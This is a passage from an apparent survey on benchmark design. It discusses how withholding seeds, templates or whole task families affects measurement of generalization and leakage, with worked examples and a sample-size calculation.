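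A small gap can also mean that the agent has learned nothing. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends measuring how random play scores on both sets of levels. In Heist, a game about collecting keys, longer training raised the score on familiar levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels the agents still scored about the same as random play, so the gap grew entirely because they got better at the levels they had practised.

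Tests on new templates are rarer than tests on new seeds. In a text version of Sokoban, the best models that Chen and colleagues trained on small boards solved about 80% of test boards of the same type, but fewer than 30% of larger boards with two boxes. The change of board type may not explain the whole difference, because 246 of the 512 test seeds for the small boards produced a board that was also in the training pool, and puzzles with two boxes are harder for any solver.

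*Less is More* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned on four kinds of problem about graphs (networks of points and lines). The models struggled with new kinds of graph problem. When asked to find a loop, for instance, they tended to run the right search but did not stop when they got back to the starting point. They learned the new tasks quickly from just 30 examples of each, in most cases better than models without the earlier training. A withheld template may therefore protect a test well until a few dozen of its items leak.

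Fast progress on generated tasks is also a poor guide to wider ability. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports training the small model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, either on single generated tasks or on problems that chained several together. The model earned rewards faster on the single tasks, but training on the chained ones led to better results on problems outside the training set. An evaluator who tested only fresh seeds of the single tasks might have picked the wrong training method.

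### Withholding seeds, templates or whole families

An evaluator can withhold more than the seed. Withholding a wider category of material guards against more kinds of learning, but makes it harder to show that the public and private parts are equally difficult.

| Kept private | What no longer helps the model | What still helps | Difficulty of the private part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Remembered answers | Practice on other seeds of the same template | Nearly the same, apart from chance |
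| Templates | Practice on the public templates' exact patterns | Practice on similar templates | Similar if the split is random |
| Task families | Practice on closely related templates | General skill and familiarity with the test format | May be quite different |

Private seeds are enough to detect a leaked snapshot. They take little effort to use, and because public and private items come from the same template, a difference in scores is easy to interpret. They stop being useful once developers train on the generator or on many of its outputs. Keeping the code private while publishing snapshots, as MATH() did, delays this, but each snapshot gives developers another example of every template.

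Private templates test whether a model has learned more than the public patterns. The evaluator should write all the templates first and then choose at random which to withhold, so that the two groups differ in difficulty only by chance. Suppose a model scores 90% on public seeds, 89% on private seeds of the same templates and 74% on private templates. It has memorised few individual items, but 15 points of its score depend on the public templates. If an older model that never saw any of the templates scores 75% on both groups, the 15-point drop is unlikely to be due to harder private templates.

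The number of templates limits this comparison, and more seeds for each template would hardly help. If a model's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 15-point difference with 80% power takes about 63 templates in each group, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 565.

Withholding whole families of tasks gives the most demanding test. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that the organisers of the NeurIPS 2020 Procgen competition evaluated entries on four complete games that they had withheld. A training method tuned too closely to the 16 public games would have had trouble with these. But a low score on an unfamiliar game can also mean that the game is hard, and with only four games, the results depend heavily on which ones happened to be chosen.

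The boundary between a new template and a new family is not sharp, so it helps to state how close each test template is to the training material. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, sorts its 12 benchmark templates by this closeness. Four are longer versions of training templates, and seven share parts of their structure with training templates. Only one uses a structure and tools found in none of the 15 training templates. An average over the 12 would therefore mostly measure performance on familiar patterns, and one template is too few to measure performance on unfamiliar ones.
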